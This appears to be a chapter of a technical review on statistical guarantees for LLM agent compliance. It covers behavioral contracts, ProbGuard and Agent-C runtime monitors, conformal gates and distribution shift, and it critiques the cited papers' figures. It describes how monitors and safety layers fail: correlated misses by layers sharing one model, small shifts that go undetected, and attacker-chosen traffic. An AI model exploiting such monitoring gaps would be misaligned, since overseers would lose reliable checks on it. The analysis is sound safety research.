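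These limits also depend on conditions that the milestone tests don't check. The agent must have no route to its goal except through the milestones, and whatever happened earlier, its chance of passing a milestone in use must be no higher than its chance from the prepared state. An agent that learns from its failures breaks the second condition. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete the whole task.

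A hidden common cause can also break the condition. For example, an agent might pass both of a task's milestones whenever a certain security setting is off and neither when it is on. If the setting is off in 8.8% of cases, the pass rate for each milestone tested separately is 8.8%. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.8% chance of completing the task in two attempts, but the actual chance is 8.8%.

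## Agent Behavioral Contracts: guarantees for whole sessions and chains of agents

In most work, a session of twenty steps is compliant only if every step is, whereas in the milestone tests an agent had to succeed several times to do harm. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a way to specify this requirement, check it at each step and attach a probability to the whole session.

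### What a contract contains

The proposal borrows from Design by Contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer described for ordinary software in 1992. Each part of a program declares what it needs before it starts and what it will deliver. Bhardwaj's version for agents has four parts:

- Preconditions must hold before the session starts. For example, the customer has logged in.
- Invariants must hold in every state of the session, such as "no personal data in the output".
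- Governance rules apply to every action. A spending limit is one, and a ban on a certain tool is another.
- Recovery is a list of corrective actions, such as asking the model to rewrite its answer.

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. Breaking a hard constraint even once breaches the contract. An agent may break a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers soon enough.

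An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" a contract over a session of T steps if two statements are true whenever the preconditions hold:

1. With probability at least p, the agent meets all hard constraints at every step.
2. With probability at least p, each time the share of soft constraints that it meets falls below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Here p corresponds to 1 − δ in the claim P(compliant) ≥ 1 − δ. Bhardwaj's δ, written δ_soft below, is instead the share of soft constraints that the agent may break at one step. It does not measure how often sessions fail. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) confuse the two in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, where they describe Bhardwaj's δ as setting a confidence level of 1 − δ.

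One of Bhardwaj's examples has p = 0.99, δ_soft = 0.10 and k = 3. If the agent breaks one of six soft constraints, it still meets 83% of them. That is below the required 90%, so the agent has three steps to repair the lapse. With δ_soft = 0.20, the threshold would be 80% and the same lapse would not count.

For the hard constraints, each session counts as one run, so the zero-failure rule applies directly. The claim must also include the session length T, since a longer session gives the agent more chances to fail.

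### What 30 sessions per model can support

Bhardwaj tested the monitoring software, AgentAssert, on 200 invented scenarios, each a pre-written record of five to eight steps with the violations already marked. No language model took part. AgentAssert found every marked violation, so it applies the rules as written. The test didn't measure whether it would notice a leak in a real conversation, because each record already has fields for facts such as whether personal data was detected.

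The live experiments comprise 1,980 sessions in which up to seven models act as financial advisers. In the main experiment, each model completed ten tasks three times with a contract and three times without, in sessions of six turns. With a contract, the prompt listed the rules, and the monitor asked the model to try again after a soft violation. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 12 constraints on every turn. (GPT-4o-mini was also one of the seven models. Bhardwaj describes a human check of 100 sessions but gives no agreement figures from it.)

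The main result is that agents passed 88% to 100% of individual hard-constraint checks, whereas p concerns whole sessions. The reported violation counts are consistent with six hard and six soft constraints, or 36 hard checks per session. DeepSeek-R1's score of 99.5% therefore means about five failed checks in 30 sessions. Those failures could have occurred in anywhere from one to five sessions, which puts the 95% upper bound on the session failure rate between 15% and 32%. Mistral Large 3, at 88.2%, averaged 4.2 hard violations per session.

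GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini passed every hard check. If their 30 sessions were independent, the upper bound on each model's failure rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

That just supports p = 0.90, which Bhardwaj suggests may be enough for an advisory agent. A claim of p = 0.99 would need 299 clean sessions.

But the 30 sessions cover only ten tasks. If the three runs of a task always had the same result, there would be ten independent results, and the bound would rise to 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%. With the intraclass correlation estimated for Astra on ShellBench, the bound would be about 20%. Sessions from the other experiments use the same ten tasks, so they can't lower the bound below 25.9% without an assumption about repeated runs. Bhardwaj also designed the tasks instead of sampling them, so any bound applies only to further tasks designed in the same way.

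For certification, Bhardwaj recommends Wald's sequential probability ratio test, although the experiments don't use it. The test compares p = 0.90 with p = 0.95 by keeping a running score. Each clean session adds ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054, and each failed session subtracts ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693. The agent passes when the score reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. Passing takes at least 55 sessions, and an agent whose true p is 0.95 needs about 159 on average. The tester can check the score after every session because the stopping rule is fixed in advance and accounts for repeated checks.

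An ordinary test of fixed size needs about 290 sessions to distinguish p = 0.90 from p = 0.95, and the sequential test reduces that number by a little under half. Bhardwaj reports a 60- to 120-fold reduction, but relative to the 18,445 sessions required under Hoeffding's inequality. That many sessions would estimate p to within one percentage point, which is a much harder task. The sequential test requires the sessions to be independent.

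### One soft violation on every turn

The models averaged 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with a contract, compared with 0 to 0.3 without one. Bhardwaj calls this the transparency effect and compares it to a test suite, which reveals bugs that were already there.

The experiment doesn't support that reading. After the uncontracted sessions ended, Bhardwaj ran them through the same evaluator with the same constraints. This should have revealed violations missed during the sessions, but hardly any appeared. Either the contract made the models behave worse, or the evaluation treated the two groups differently.

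GPT-5.2's figures suggest the latter. Its mean of 6.07 violations and effect size of 33.82 (the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread) fit 28 sessions with exactly six soft violations and two with seven. That is about one per turn with almost no variation, which looks more like a rule the evaluator marks as broken every time than lapses in tone.

Recovery has a similar problem. Bhardwaj reports that GPT-5.2 recovered from 100% of violations and that scoring used the corrected answers. Yet its soft compliance was 83.1% whether recovery was on or off. If those scores are right, the model would fail the soft guarantee at δ_soft = 0.10 in practically every session, whatever the value of k. Switching recovery off did lower a composite "reliability index" from 0.949 to 0.741, but the index includes a term for recovery.

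The comparison is clearer for the hard constraints. The contract raised compliance with them from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The other five models were already close to 100% without it. Putting the rules in the prompt plausibly produces a modest gain.

### What the theorems assume

The main theorem concerns drift, a score D between 0 and 1 for how far the agent has moved from its contract. Bhardwaj models it with the equation

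dD = (a − γD) dt + σ dW,

where a is the rate at which behavior naturally drifts, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. (Bhardwaj writes α for a.) The correction grows with the drift, so D settles around a/γ, with a variance of σ²/2γ. Physicists know this as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and the proof is standard.

The result therefore applies only if agents behave as the equation describes. Even then, it limits only average drift, and an agent with low average drift can still leak a password once. The condition Bhardwaj emphasizes, γ > a, guarantees only that average drift is below 1, which is true of any score that cannot exceed 1.

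The measurements don't test the model well. Drift (D) is supposed to combine broken constraints with changes in the agent's mix of actions, and those changes should give early warning. In the main experiment, though, the reported drift of all seven models equals the share of failed checks, to within rounding. In a second experiment with 12 turns per session, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the last. Under the equation, average drift moves towards its long-run level in ever smaller steps, so it shouldn't stay flat and then climb. Bhardwaj also did not calculate drift for sessions without a contract, so there was no comparison group.

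A second result concerns recovery. Suppose each step is compliant with probability q, independently, and recovery repairs a violation with probability r. Over T steps, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

With q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, this is 0.95, compared with 0.99^100, or 0.37, without recovery. Bhardwaj describes recovery as turning exponential decay into linear decay. But under the same assumptions, recovery only cuts the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.05%. The exact chance is then 0.9995^100, or 0.951, and it still decays exponentially as T grows.

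The benefit depends on r, which has to be measured. In the 12-turn sessions, recovery succeeded every time for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, half the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3. With r = 0.17, the guaranteed figure drops from 0.95 to 0.17. The formula covers only soft constraints, because a corrective prompt can't undo an action such as sending an email.

### Twenty steps at 99%

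Suppose a session has twenty steps and each is compliant with probability 0.99. The chance that all twenty are compliant depends on how the failures overlap.

With no assumption about dependence, the probability that at least one step fails is at most 20 × 1%, so the session is compliant with probability at least 0.80. The worst case is when no session contains more than one failure, because the failures then affect as many sessions as possible. If the steps are independent, the probability of compliance is 0.99^20, or about 0.818. If all twenty steps fail in the same 1% of sessions, it is 0.99.

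Bhardwaj applies the same reasoning to chains of agents, where one agent's output is the next one's input. The theorem has four logical conditions. Each output must have the right type and meet the next agent's preconditions, the agents' governance rules must not conflict, and one agent's recovery action must not spoil the next agent's input. If conditional independence is also assumed, the probabilities for the agents and the handoffs between them multiply. Five agents at 0.95 and four handoffs at 0.98 give 0.714 for the whole chain.

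| System | No assumption | Independent failures | Failures overlap completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps at 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.99 |
| Five agents at 0.95, four handoffs at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.714 | 0.95 |
| Three safety layers at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.787 | 0.90 |

When the parts are this reliable, assuming they are independent raises the guaranteed figure only slightly, so a cautious tester can do without the assumption. With or without it, each step in a twenty-step session needs a reliability of about 0.9995 for the whole session to reach 0.99.

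Agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. Bhardwaj warns in one place that this makes the product of their reliabilities too optimistic, and says in another that positive correlation makes it too cautious. The second claim is correct when the individual reliabilities are fixed, because failures that coincide affect fewer sessions. The greater danger is that the individual reliabilities are wrong, for example if a tester measured the second agent on tidy inputs but the first agent's output is long, oddly formatted or subtly mistaken.

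Estimation errors add up too. Suppose a tester tries each of the twenty steps 299 times and sees no failures. The Bonferroni correction gives each of the twenty bounds an error probability of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The upper bound on each step's failure rate is then 1.98%, and the bound for the session is 20 × 1.98%, or about 40%. If the tester instead runs 299 complete sessions, which is the same number of steps, and sees no failures, the bound for the session is 1%.

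The separate bounds are so weak because they allow for every step being at its limit at once. Analysing the twenty sets of results together would remove most of this weakness, but then no step would have its own certificate to reuse in another chain. If a system can be run from end to end, testing whole sessions is the better choice.

### Safety layers that share a model

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs three safety layers because the information each layer needs becomes available at a different time. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms. A user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. An operational layer checks the current situation, and may detect that one room is closed for a medical procedure. A functional layer controls speed and force while the robot moves. The system is safe only if all three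 layers work correctly.

For three layers with illustrative reliabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the guaranteed minimum combined reliability is 0.77. Bensalem and colleagues try to improve on this by adding the chance that each pair of layers fails together. With 2% for each of the three pairs, they get 0.83. But their formula doesn't subtract the chance that all three fail at once, so 0.83 is an upper limit, not a minimum. Their own exact figure for the same case is 0.826. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid minimum of 0.81.

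They prefer to multiply conditional probabilities, each measured on the cases that the earlier layers handled correctly. Their figures give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. This formula is exact and doesn't assume independence, so the result should match 0.826. It doesn't because the inputs are inconsistent. A conditional probability of 0.94 implies that the first two layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, not 2%. The numbers are only illustrative, but a real safety case could easily contain the same inconsistency.

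If all three layers use the same language model, a single weakness can disable them together. When every layer must work, multiplying their reliabilities as if failures were independent therefore underestimates overall reliability, as Bensalem and colleagues note. When one layer backs up another, assuming independence overestimates overall reliability. Suppose a filter and a reviewer each miss 5% of data leaks. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of leaks get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same leaks, 5% get past both, because the reviewer catches nothing the filter missed.

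Bensalem and colleagues suggest using a different language model in each layer, though models trained on similar data will still share some failures. A functional layer based on a physical model of the robot is more clearly independent of the language models in other layers.

Layers can also interfere with each other. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the cloud provider's stricter content filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions, apparently because the contract put words such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints" into the prompt. Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter, so the published results hold only for that configuration.

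### ProbGuard: predicting trouble from past runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the risk while the agent is working. The method has four steps:

1. An expert picks a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of facts is a state.
2. The software records past runs and counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In one example, the stove was off and the agent in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.8%.
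3. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. From the chain, the software calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state.
4. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The accuracy guarantee is about step 3. With enough runs, the calculated chance of staying safe is within ε of the true chain's value, except with probability δ. This δ is the error probability called α elsewhere in the text. For ε = 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving tests need 185 to 1,016 runs for a guarantee about one safety property. The household tests need 530 to 100,000 runs for a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once. They used 30 runs per scenario or task, which they say is too few to certify anything.

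Even a certified chain would be too imprecise to support a 1% claim. With an error of 0.1, an agent with a calculated 99% chance of staying safe might really have only an 89% chance. The figure of 185 matches Hoeffding's inequality, which would require 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01.

The guarantee also assumes that the true process is a Markov chain over the chosen states. If the agent is more likely to forget the stove after a long phone call, and no state records the call, more runs will only make the wrong model more precise. Notes and files left over from an earlier attempt cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover a poor choice of states.

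ProbGuard can be useful as a warning system even without the guarantee. A household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of simulated tasks without monitoring. Adding warnings to the prompt cut this to 14.1%, but also reduced task completion from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe behavior to 2.6%, but the agent then completed only 10.4% of tasks. In simulated driving, a strict threshold gave up to 38.7 seconds' warning of a violation, but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario tested. The loosest threshold raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds' warning.

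A reliability claim would still require measuring the agent's failure rate with its monitor switched on, because the chain describes how the agent behaved before there were any warnings, and the warnings are meant to change that behavior.

### Agent-C: blocking the forbidden action

Some requirements need no estimate, because software can make a violation impossible. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about order and state, such as "verify the customer's identity before opening the account". Agent-C translates each rule into formal logic, and a solver checks each action against the rules while the model is writing it. If the action would break a rule, Agent-C discards that part of the output and has the model generate a compliant alternative.

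On simulated retail and airline tasks, the share of behavior that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. If the rule is complete, the recorded state is accurate and every action passes through the checker, the agent can't break the rule, however unreliable the model is. The 100% therefore doesn't depend on the number of test runs, though testing is still worthwhile to find bugs in the checker.

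Bhardwaj's contracts did not provide this kind of protection in the experiments. The monitor requested a new answer after a soft violation but only logged hard violations. A hard rule such as "no unauthorized trades" needs intervention more than a soft one does, and a program could enforce it by refusing the trade before it happens.

Blocking an action doesn't complete the task. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.3% for useful work and GPT-5 scored 64.3%, both slightly higher than without it. If compliance includes completing the task, P(compliant) is therefore well below 1 and still has to be estimated. The chance that the formal rules fail to capture what the company meant also has to be estimated.

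Some rules fall between these cases because a program can enforce them only with the help of an unreliable detector. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes an agent that tries to send text to an outside service. The text draws on two messages, and a classifier gives them a 45% and a 25% chance of containing confidential information. A monitor that applies a 50% threshold to each message separately lets both through. But the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%, depending on how the two are related, so a monitor that applies the threshold to the whole action blocks it.

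Their monitor calculates such an upper limit for everything the agent has done so far, without assuming independence. For tools that sometimes fail, such as a program that removes personal data, it uses the Clopper-Pearson bound from test results. The decision to block is then automatic, but it relies on an estimated probability, which is valid only if the tool fails as often in use as in testing and an attacker can't make it fail more often.

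For the refund agent, software can enforce a maximum amount, an identity check before any payment and a limit of one refund per order. But someone has to judge whether a photo shows damage if the policy covers only damaged goods, and a detector for other customers' data will miss some leaks. Those two parts of the claim still need the 299 runs.

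## A certified assistant when its traffic changes

An agent can hand doubtful requests to a person, and a reliability claim then has to cover only the requests it handles itself. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such systems in *Available Guardrails*. A gate scores how likely the system is to be right about each request, and the system answers only if the score reaches a threshold that carries a statistical guarantee. In one set of experiments, they changed the traffic after fixing the threshold and measured how well the guarantee still held.

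The guarantee concerns precision, the share of answered requests that the system gets right. A precision target of 90% sets δ, the tolerated failure rate among answered requests, at 10%. (The paper calls this rate α and uses δ for the error probability.) A gate, like the refund agent, could meet its target by refusing everything, so precision is reported with coverage, the share of requests that the system answers.

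### How the threshold gets its guarantee

The tester chooses the threshold by trying candidates on labelled requests that played no part in building the system, a process called calibration on held-out data. Requests from the training data would make the gate look better than it is. Priye and colleagues fix the score, the order of the candidate thresholds and the source of the calibration requests before they draw any. They also fix in advance any groups of requests that are to have their own guarantees.

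Trying many thresholds and keeping the best would weaken the evidence, just as picking the best of 59 configurations does. Learn-then-Test, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors proposed in 2021, avoids this by treating each threshold as a separate hypothesis to test. In the version used here, the tester works down a fixed list:

1. Start with a strict threshold and count the errors among the calibration requests that pass it.
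2. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate.
3. If the bound is at most δ, certify this threshold and move to the next lower one.
4. At the first threshold that fails the test, stop and use the last one that passed.

Suppose δ is 10% and α is 5%. At a threshold of 0.9, the system answers 100 calibration requests and gets 3 wrong. A system with a true failure rate of 10% would get 3 or fewer wrong only 0.8% of the time, which is below α, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, the system gets 7 of 150 wrong. The corresponding probability is 1.4%, so this threshold also passes. At 0.7, it gets 14 of 200 wrong and the probability is 9.3%, so the test fails and the gate uses 0.8. The observed failure rate at 0.7 was only 7%, but 200 requests are too few to show that the true rate is below 10%.

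The tester needs no Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true failure rate is above δ only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most α.

Separate guarantees for separate groups do need the correction, and they require many calibration requests. With a 90% precision target, α = 5% and a true failure rate of 5%, 179 answered calibration requests give an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 requests per group. If the true failure rate is 9%, just below the 10% the target allows, it takes 13,407 per group.

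Priye and colleagues also put a certified gate on the tool calls of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model that got 83% of the calls right without the gate. The gate let through 79% of calls at a precision target of 80%, but only 17% at a target of 90%. These results are for single calls, and a claim about whole runs would be even harder to support.

### An average over calibration sets, or a bound for one system

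Conformal risk control is a related method that needs fewer calibration requests and gives a weaker guarantee. In the version that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, the tester first defines a loss, for example 1 if the system answers a request wrongly and 0 otherwise. If the system answers k of n calibration requests wrongly at some threshold, the rule is to use the lowest threshold for which

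(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ.

The proof relies on exchangeability. Requests are exchangeable if shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are tickets drawn without replacement from a single pile, even though they aren't independent. If the n calibration requests and the next request are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. At most k + 1 of these are failures, even if the next one is, which gives the fraction in the rule. The full proof also has to account for the threshold being chosen using the calibration requests, and that step requires that the loss never rise as the gate becomes stricter.

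With δ = 1%, the rule can work with 99 calibration requests, whereas the zero-failure rule needs 299. But the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. Suppose the system would answer 5% of requests wrongly without a gate, and no two requests have the same score. With 99 calibration requests, the rule picks a threshold that lets through wrong answers to more than 1% of requests about 37% of the time, and to more than 2% about 14% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with a single calibration score and a target of 50%, where the actual error rate can be anything from 0 to 100%.

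Learn-then-Test is the better fit for P(compliant) ≥ 1 − δ because a shop has only one calibration set and can't tell whether that set understates the failure rate. With probability at least 1 − α, the particular gate that Learn-then-Test produces has a failure rate of at most δ. Neither method guarantees anything about a particular request, or about a group of customers that didn't get a separate guarantee.

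The rule requires a loss that cannot rise as the gate becomes stricter. The share of all requests that get a wrong answer meets this requirement, but the share of answered requests that do can rise, because a stricter gate may remove mostly correct answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their rule can fail by almost any amount when the loss can rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) develops guarantees for such cases. A tester using the original rule therefore limits wrong answers as a share of all requests, not of answered requests. If at most 5% of all requests get a wrong answer and the system answers 78% of them, up to 6.4% of its answers may be wrong.

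### Three kinds of shift

Both methods assume that requests in use come from the same source as the calibration requests. Let x be a request and y the outcome that would be correct for it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review how this assumption fails in practice, and their definitions can be applied to the refund agent as follows:

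- Covariate shift: the distribution of x changes, but the correct outcome for a given x does not. In December, more customers write about late parcels.
- Label shift: the mix of outcomes changes, but requests with a given outcome look the same as before. A faulty batch of kettles raises the share of customers who are owed a refund, and they describe the fault much as earlier customers did.
- Conditional shift (Hodge and colleagues call it concept shift): the requests stay the same, but the correct outcome changes. The shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, so a refund that was compliant in September is now a violation.

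The definition of x is partly a choice. If x is only the customer's message, a change in the payment software is a conditional shift, because the same message now leads to a different result. If x also includes the state of the software, the same change is a covariate shift.

Priye and colleagues ran their shift experiments on CLINC150, a public set of short requests to a virtual assistant. The system has to assign each request to one of 150 intents, such as checking a bank balance, but some requests are out of scope and match none. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the calibration pool and 18.18% of the official test set, so a system calibrated on the pool and deployed on the test set would already face a label shift.

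When the researchers raised the out-of-scope share to 30% and left the gate unchanged, precision fell to 75.3%. The target was 90%, so the error rate per answer was about two and a half times the intended 10%.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any change in the system. Suppose it gets 97% of its in-scope answers right, and it also answers out-of-scope requests, two-thirds as often as the others and always wrongly. Precision is then 93% with 6.25% out-of-scope traffic, 84% with 18.18% and 75% with 30%. (The rates are invented, but they come close to the measured result.)

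### How much a shift can add to the failure rate

There is a simple limit on the damage. Let P(x) be the probability of task x in the test, Q(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the probability that the agent fails on it. The failure rate is Σ P(x)f(x) in the test and Σ Q(x)f(x) in use, and the difference is

Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · f(x).

Tasks that are less common in use than in the test can only lower this sum. For the others, f(x) is at most 1. The difference is therefore at most the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the tasks that are more common in use, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. So

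failure rate in use ≤ tested failure rate + total variation distance.

When an assistant's traffic changes, its error rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of requests. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tasks in common. On CLINC, raising the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30% gives a distance of 0.2375, or 23.75 percentage points, if nothing else changes. If at most 10% of requests got wrong answers before, at most 33.75% could get them afterwards. Mandap and colleagues prove the same inequality for false alarms in a screen for AI-written text.

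Now suppose that 5% of an agent's traffic is of a kind that the test never included, and that the remaining 95% is distributed exactly as in the test. The tester has shown a failure rate of at most 1% on the old kind. The agent might fail on every new task, so the bound for all traffic is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%.

The general inequality gives a bound of 6%, and the exact mixture gives 5.95% because the old tasks have become less common. Most of the 5.95% comes from the new tasks. Another thousand clean runs on the old tasks would lower the bound by less than one percentage point, while a small test on the new ones would lower it much more. With 368 clean runs on old tasks and 72 on new ones, the upper bounds are 1% and 5%, each with an error probability of 2.5%. The bound for all traffic is then 0.95% + 0.25%, or 1.2%.

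The distance is hard to measure. Directly comparing two samples of customer messages doesn't work, because nearly every message is unique, and even two batches from the same week would appear to have nothing in common. Mandap and colleagues say that a small sample from deployment can't certify the distance if the new distribution could be anything.

The share of a category defined beforehand is easier to bound. If none of 299 random requests from December concerns a product launched since the test, such requests make up less than 1% of December traffic, with 95% confidence. But this bound covers only the kinds of new requests that someone thought to look for.

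### Reweighting old tests

When the new traffic contains the same kinds of task in different proportions, the old test results can be reused with importance weighting, the correction from the deletion-task example. Each run gets the weight w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied these weights to conformal prediction, which is related to conformal risk control but produces ranges instead of decisions. They predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections, with ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they made some conditions more common in the test data and others less common, the ranges did so only 82.2% of the time. With exact weights, that rose to 90.8%. Weighting also made results vary more between repetitions, because it lowers the effective sample size.

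The usual formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². Suppose a tester has 300 runs, 270 on English requests and 30 on Spanish ones, and the shop then expands until half of its customers write in Spanish. Each English run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each Spanish run gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights sum to 300 and their squares sum to about 833, so the effective sample size is 300² / 833 = 108. If only three of the runs had been in Spanish, the effective sample size would have been 12.

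Even 108 is too high for a zero-failure claim. If all 300 runs finish without a failure, using 108 in the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 2.7%. But an agent that never fails in English and fails 9.5% of the time in Spanish would have about a 5% chance of completing 30 Spanish runs without a failure, and its failure rate in the new traffic would be 4.75%, above that bound.

A cautious alternative is rejection sampling, in which the tester randomly discards runs so that the rest resemble the new traffic. Each run is kept with probability equal to its weight w divided by the largest weight. In this example, all 30 Spanish runs and about 30 of the English ones remain. Applying the zero-failure rule to these roughly 60 runs gives a bound of 4.9%.

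The gap between the two ways of counting can be much larger. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one small group of cases has a weight of about 21 and all others have a weight of about 0.99, so the group must make up roughly 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the new traffic. The usual formula reduces the effective sample size by only about a sixth, but any bound that depends on the largest weight reduces it by a factor of 21. Capping the large weights makes the estimate steadier but generally introduces bias, according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026).

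Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of task that occurs in use had some chance of appearing in the test. If P(x) is zero, computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no test result to weight. This is the case for the 5% of traffic that comes from an untested kind of task, so weighting cannot improve the 5.95%.

For label shift, the ratio compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of inputs, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. When CLINC's out-of-scope share rises from 6.25% to 30%, out-of-scope requests get a weight of 4.8 and the others 0.75. Priye and colleagues used these exact ratios for rejection sampling, which would keep about 208 of every 1,000 calibration requests, and then recalibrated the gate. The table shows this repair and three others.

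| Change in traffic | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | Recalibration on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong | Recalibration on new labels | No answers | 0% |

Exact weights brought precision back above the target, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. The new traffic contains more requests it should refuse, and the gate has to be stricter to pass the same test with less calibration data.

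In practice the exact ratios are unknown, so people usually estimate them with a classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a request a 90% chance of being new, the estimated weight is 0.9/0.1, or 9. With these estimated weights, precision on CLINC reached only 86.7%, below the target. The higher coverage in that row doesn't make up for this, since the gate was meant to keep precision at 90%.

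### When the right answer changes

The last two rows of the table describe a conditional shift. Priye and colleagues left the requests alone and turned some of the system's confident correct answers into errors, much as a new returns policy would. Old and new requests have the same distribution, so every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the threshold unchanged.

With 5% of the confident correct answers changed, recalibrating on new labels restored precision to 91.3%, at roughly half the previous coverage. With 10% changed, no threshold passed in any repetition, so the gate correctly accepted no answers. If a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong, neither a stricter threshold nor more labels can yield a group of answers with 90% precision.

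Someone also has to notice when new labels are needed. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers became wrong, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If a probe is one request, 2,000 probes yield about 100 labels, and the shift adds at most two or three errors to them. Over those 2,000 requests, the system could give up to 50 additional wrong answers. Such monitoring can catch large shifts but is unreliable for small ones, and it doesn't protect customers served before the alarm.

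No statistical method can handle every possible shift. Two agents could behave identically on every task that could appear in the test, while on new tasks, which could not appear there, one always succeeds and the other always fails. Their test results would have the same distribution, so no procedure could tell them apart. An upper bound on the failure rate that is valid for both must therefore be at least the share of new tasks in the traffic. If nothing limits that share, the only valid bound is 100%. Unlabelled requests from deployment can help to limit the share, but they can't show how the agent performs on the new tasks.

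Every method that gives a useful number assumes that some shifts in traffic won't happen. Recalibration, for example, assumes that the traffic stays as it was when the new labels were collected. This assumption is least plausible when an attacker is choosing the requests.

### Two stress tests

Two other studies from 2026 calibrated a gate and then broke its assumptions on purpose.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds warnings to AI-written medical summaries. One gate flags summary sentences that the patient's record doesn't support. It uses conformal risk control to keep the share of summaries with an unflagged false sentence at or below 15%. The other gate flags important sentences in the record that the summary left out. It uses Learn-then-Test to keep the average share of omissions it misses at or below 15%, with 95% confidence. At these settings, conformal risk control can work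 with as few as 6 calibration documents, while Learn-then-Test needs at least 19, the number given by the zero-failure rule for δ = 15%.

On documents from the same source as the calibration set, both gates stayed within 15% on average on all five datasets. Bedi and colleagues then calibrated the omission gate on one dataset and used it on another. The average loss stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 combinations and was 15.5% in the remaining one. Document length affected the gate for false sentences more. After calibration on a hospital's shorter discharge records, it let through at least one false sentence in 17.5% of the longer ones. When it was calibrated on the longer records and used on the shorter ones, the figure was 8.5%. A longer document has more places for an error, and the same would apply to an agent calibrated on short conversations and then used for long ones.

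The 19 successes are weaker evidence than they look. Under normal conditions the omission gate missed only 2% to 10% of omissions, so its miss rate could rise without passing 15%. To get that margin, the gate marked 62% to 72% of the source text for review on the three datasets with the longest documents. A different shift could still push the miss rate past 15%. The 20 combinations also come from five datasets that the researchers happened to have, not from a random sample of the changes a hospital might face. Even with a random sample, one failure in 20 would give an upper bound of 21.6% on the share of changes that break the gate.

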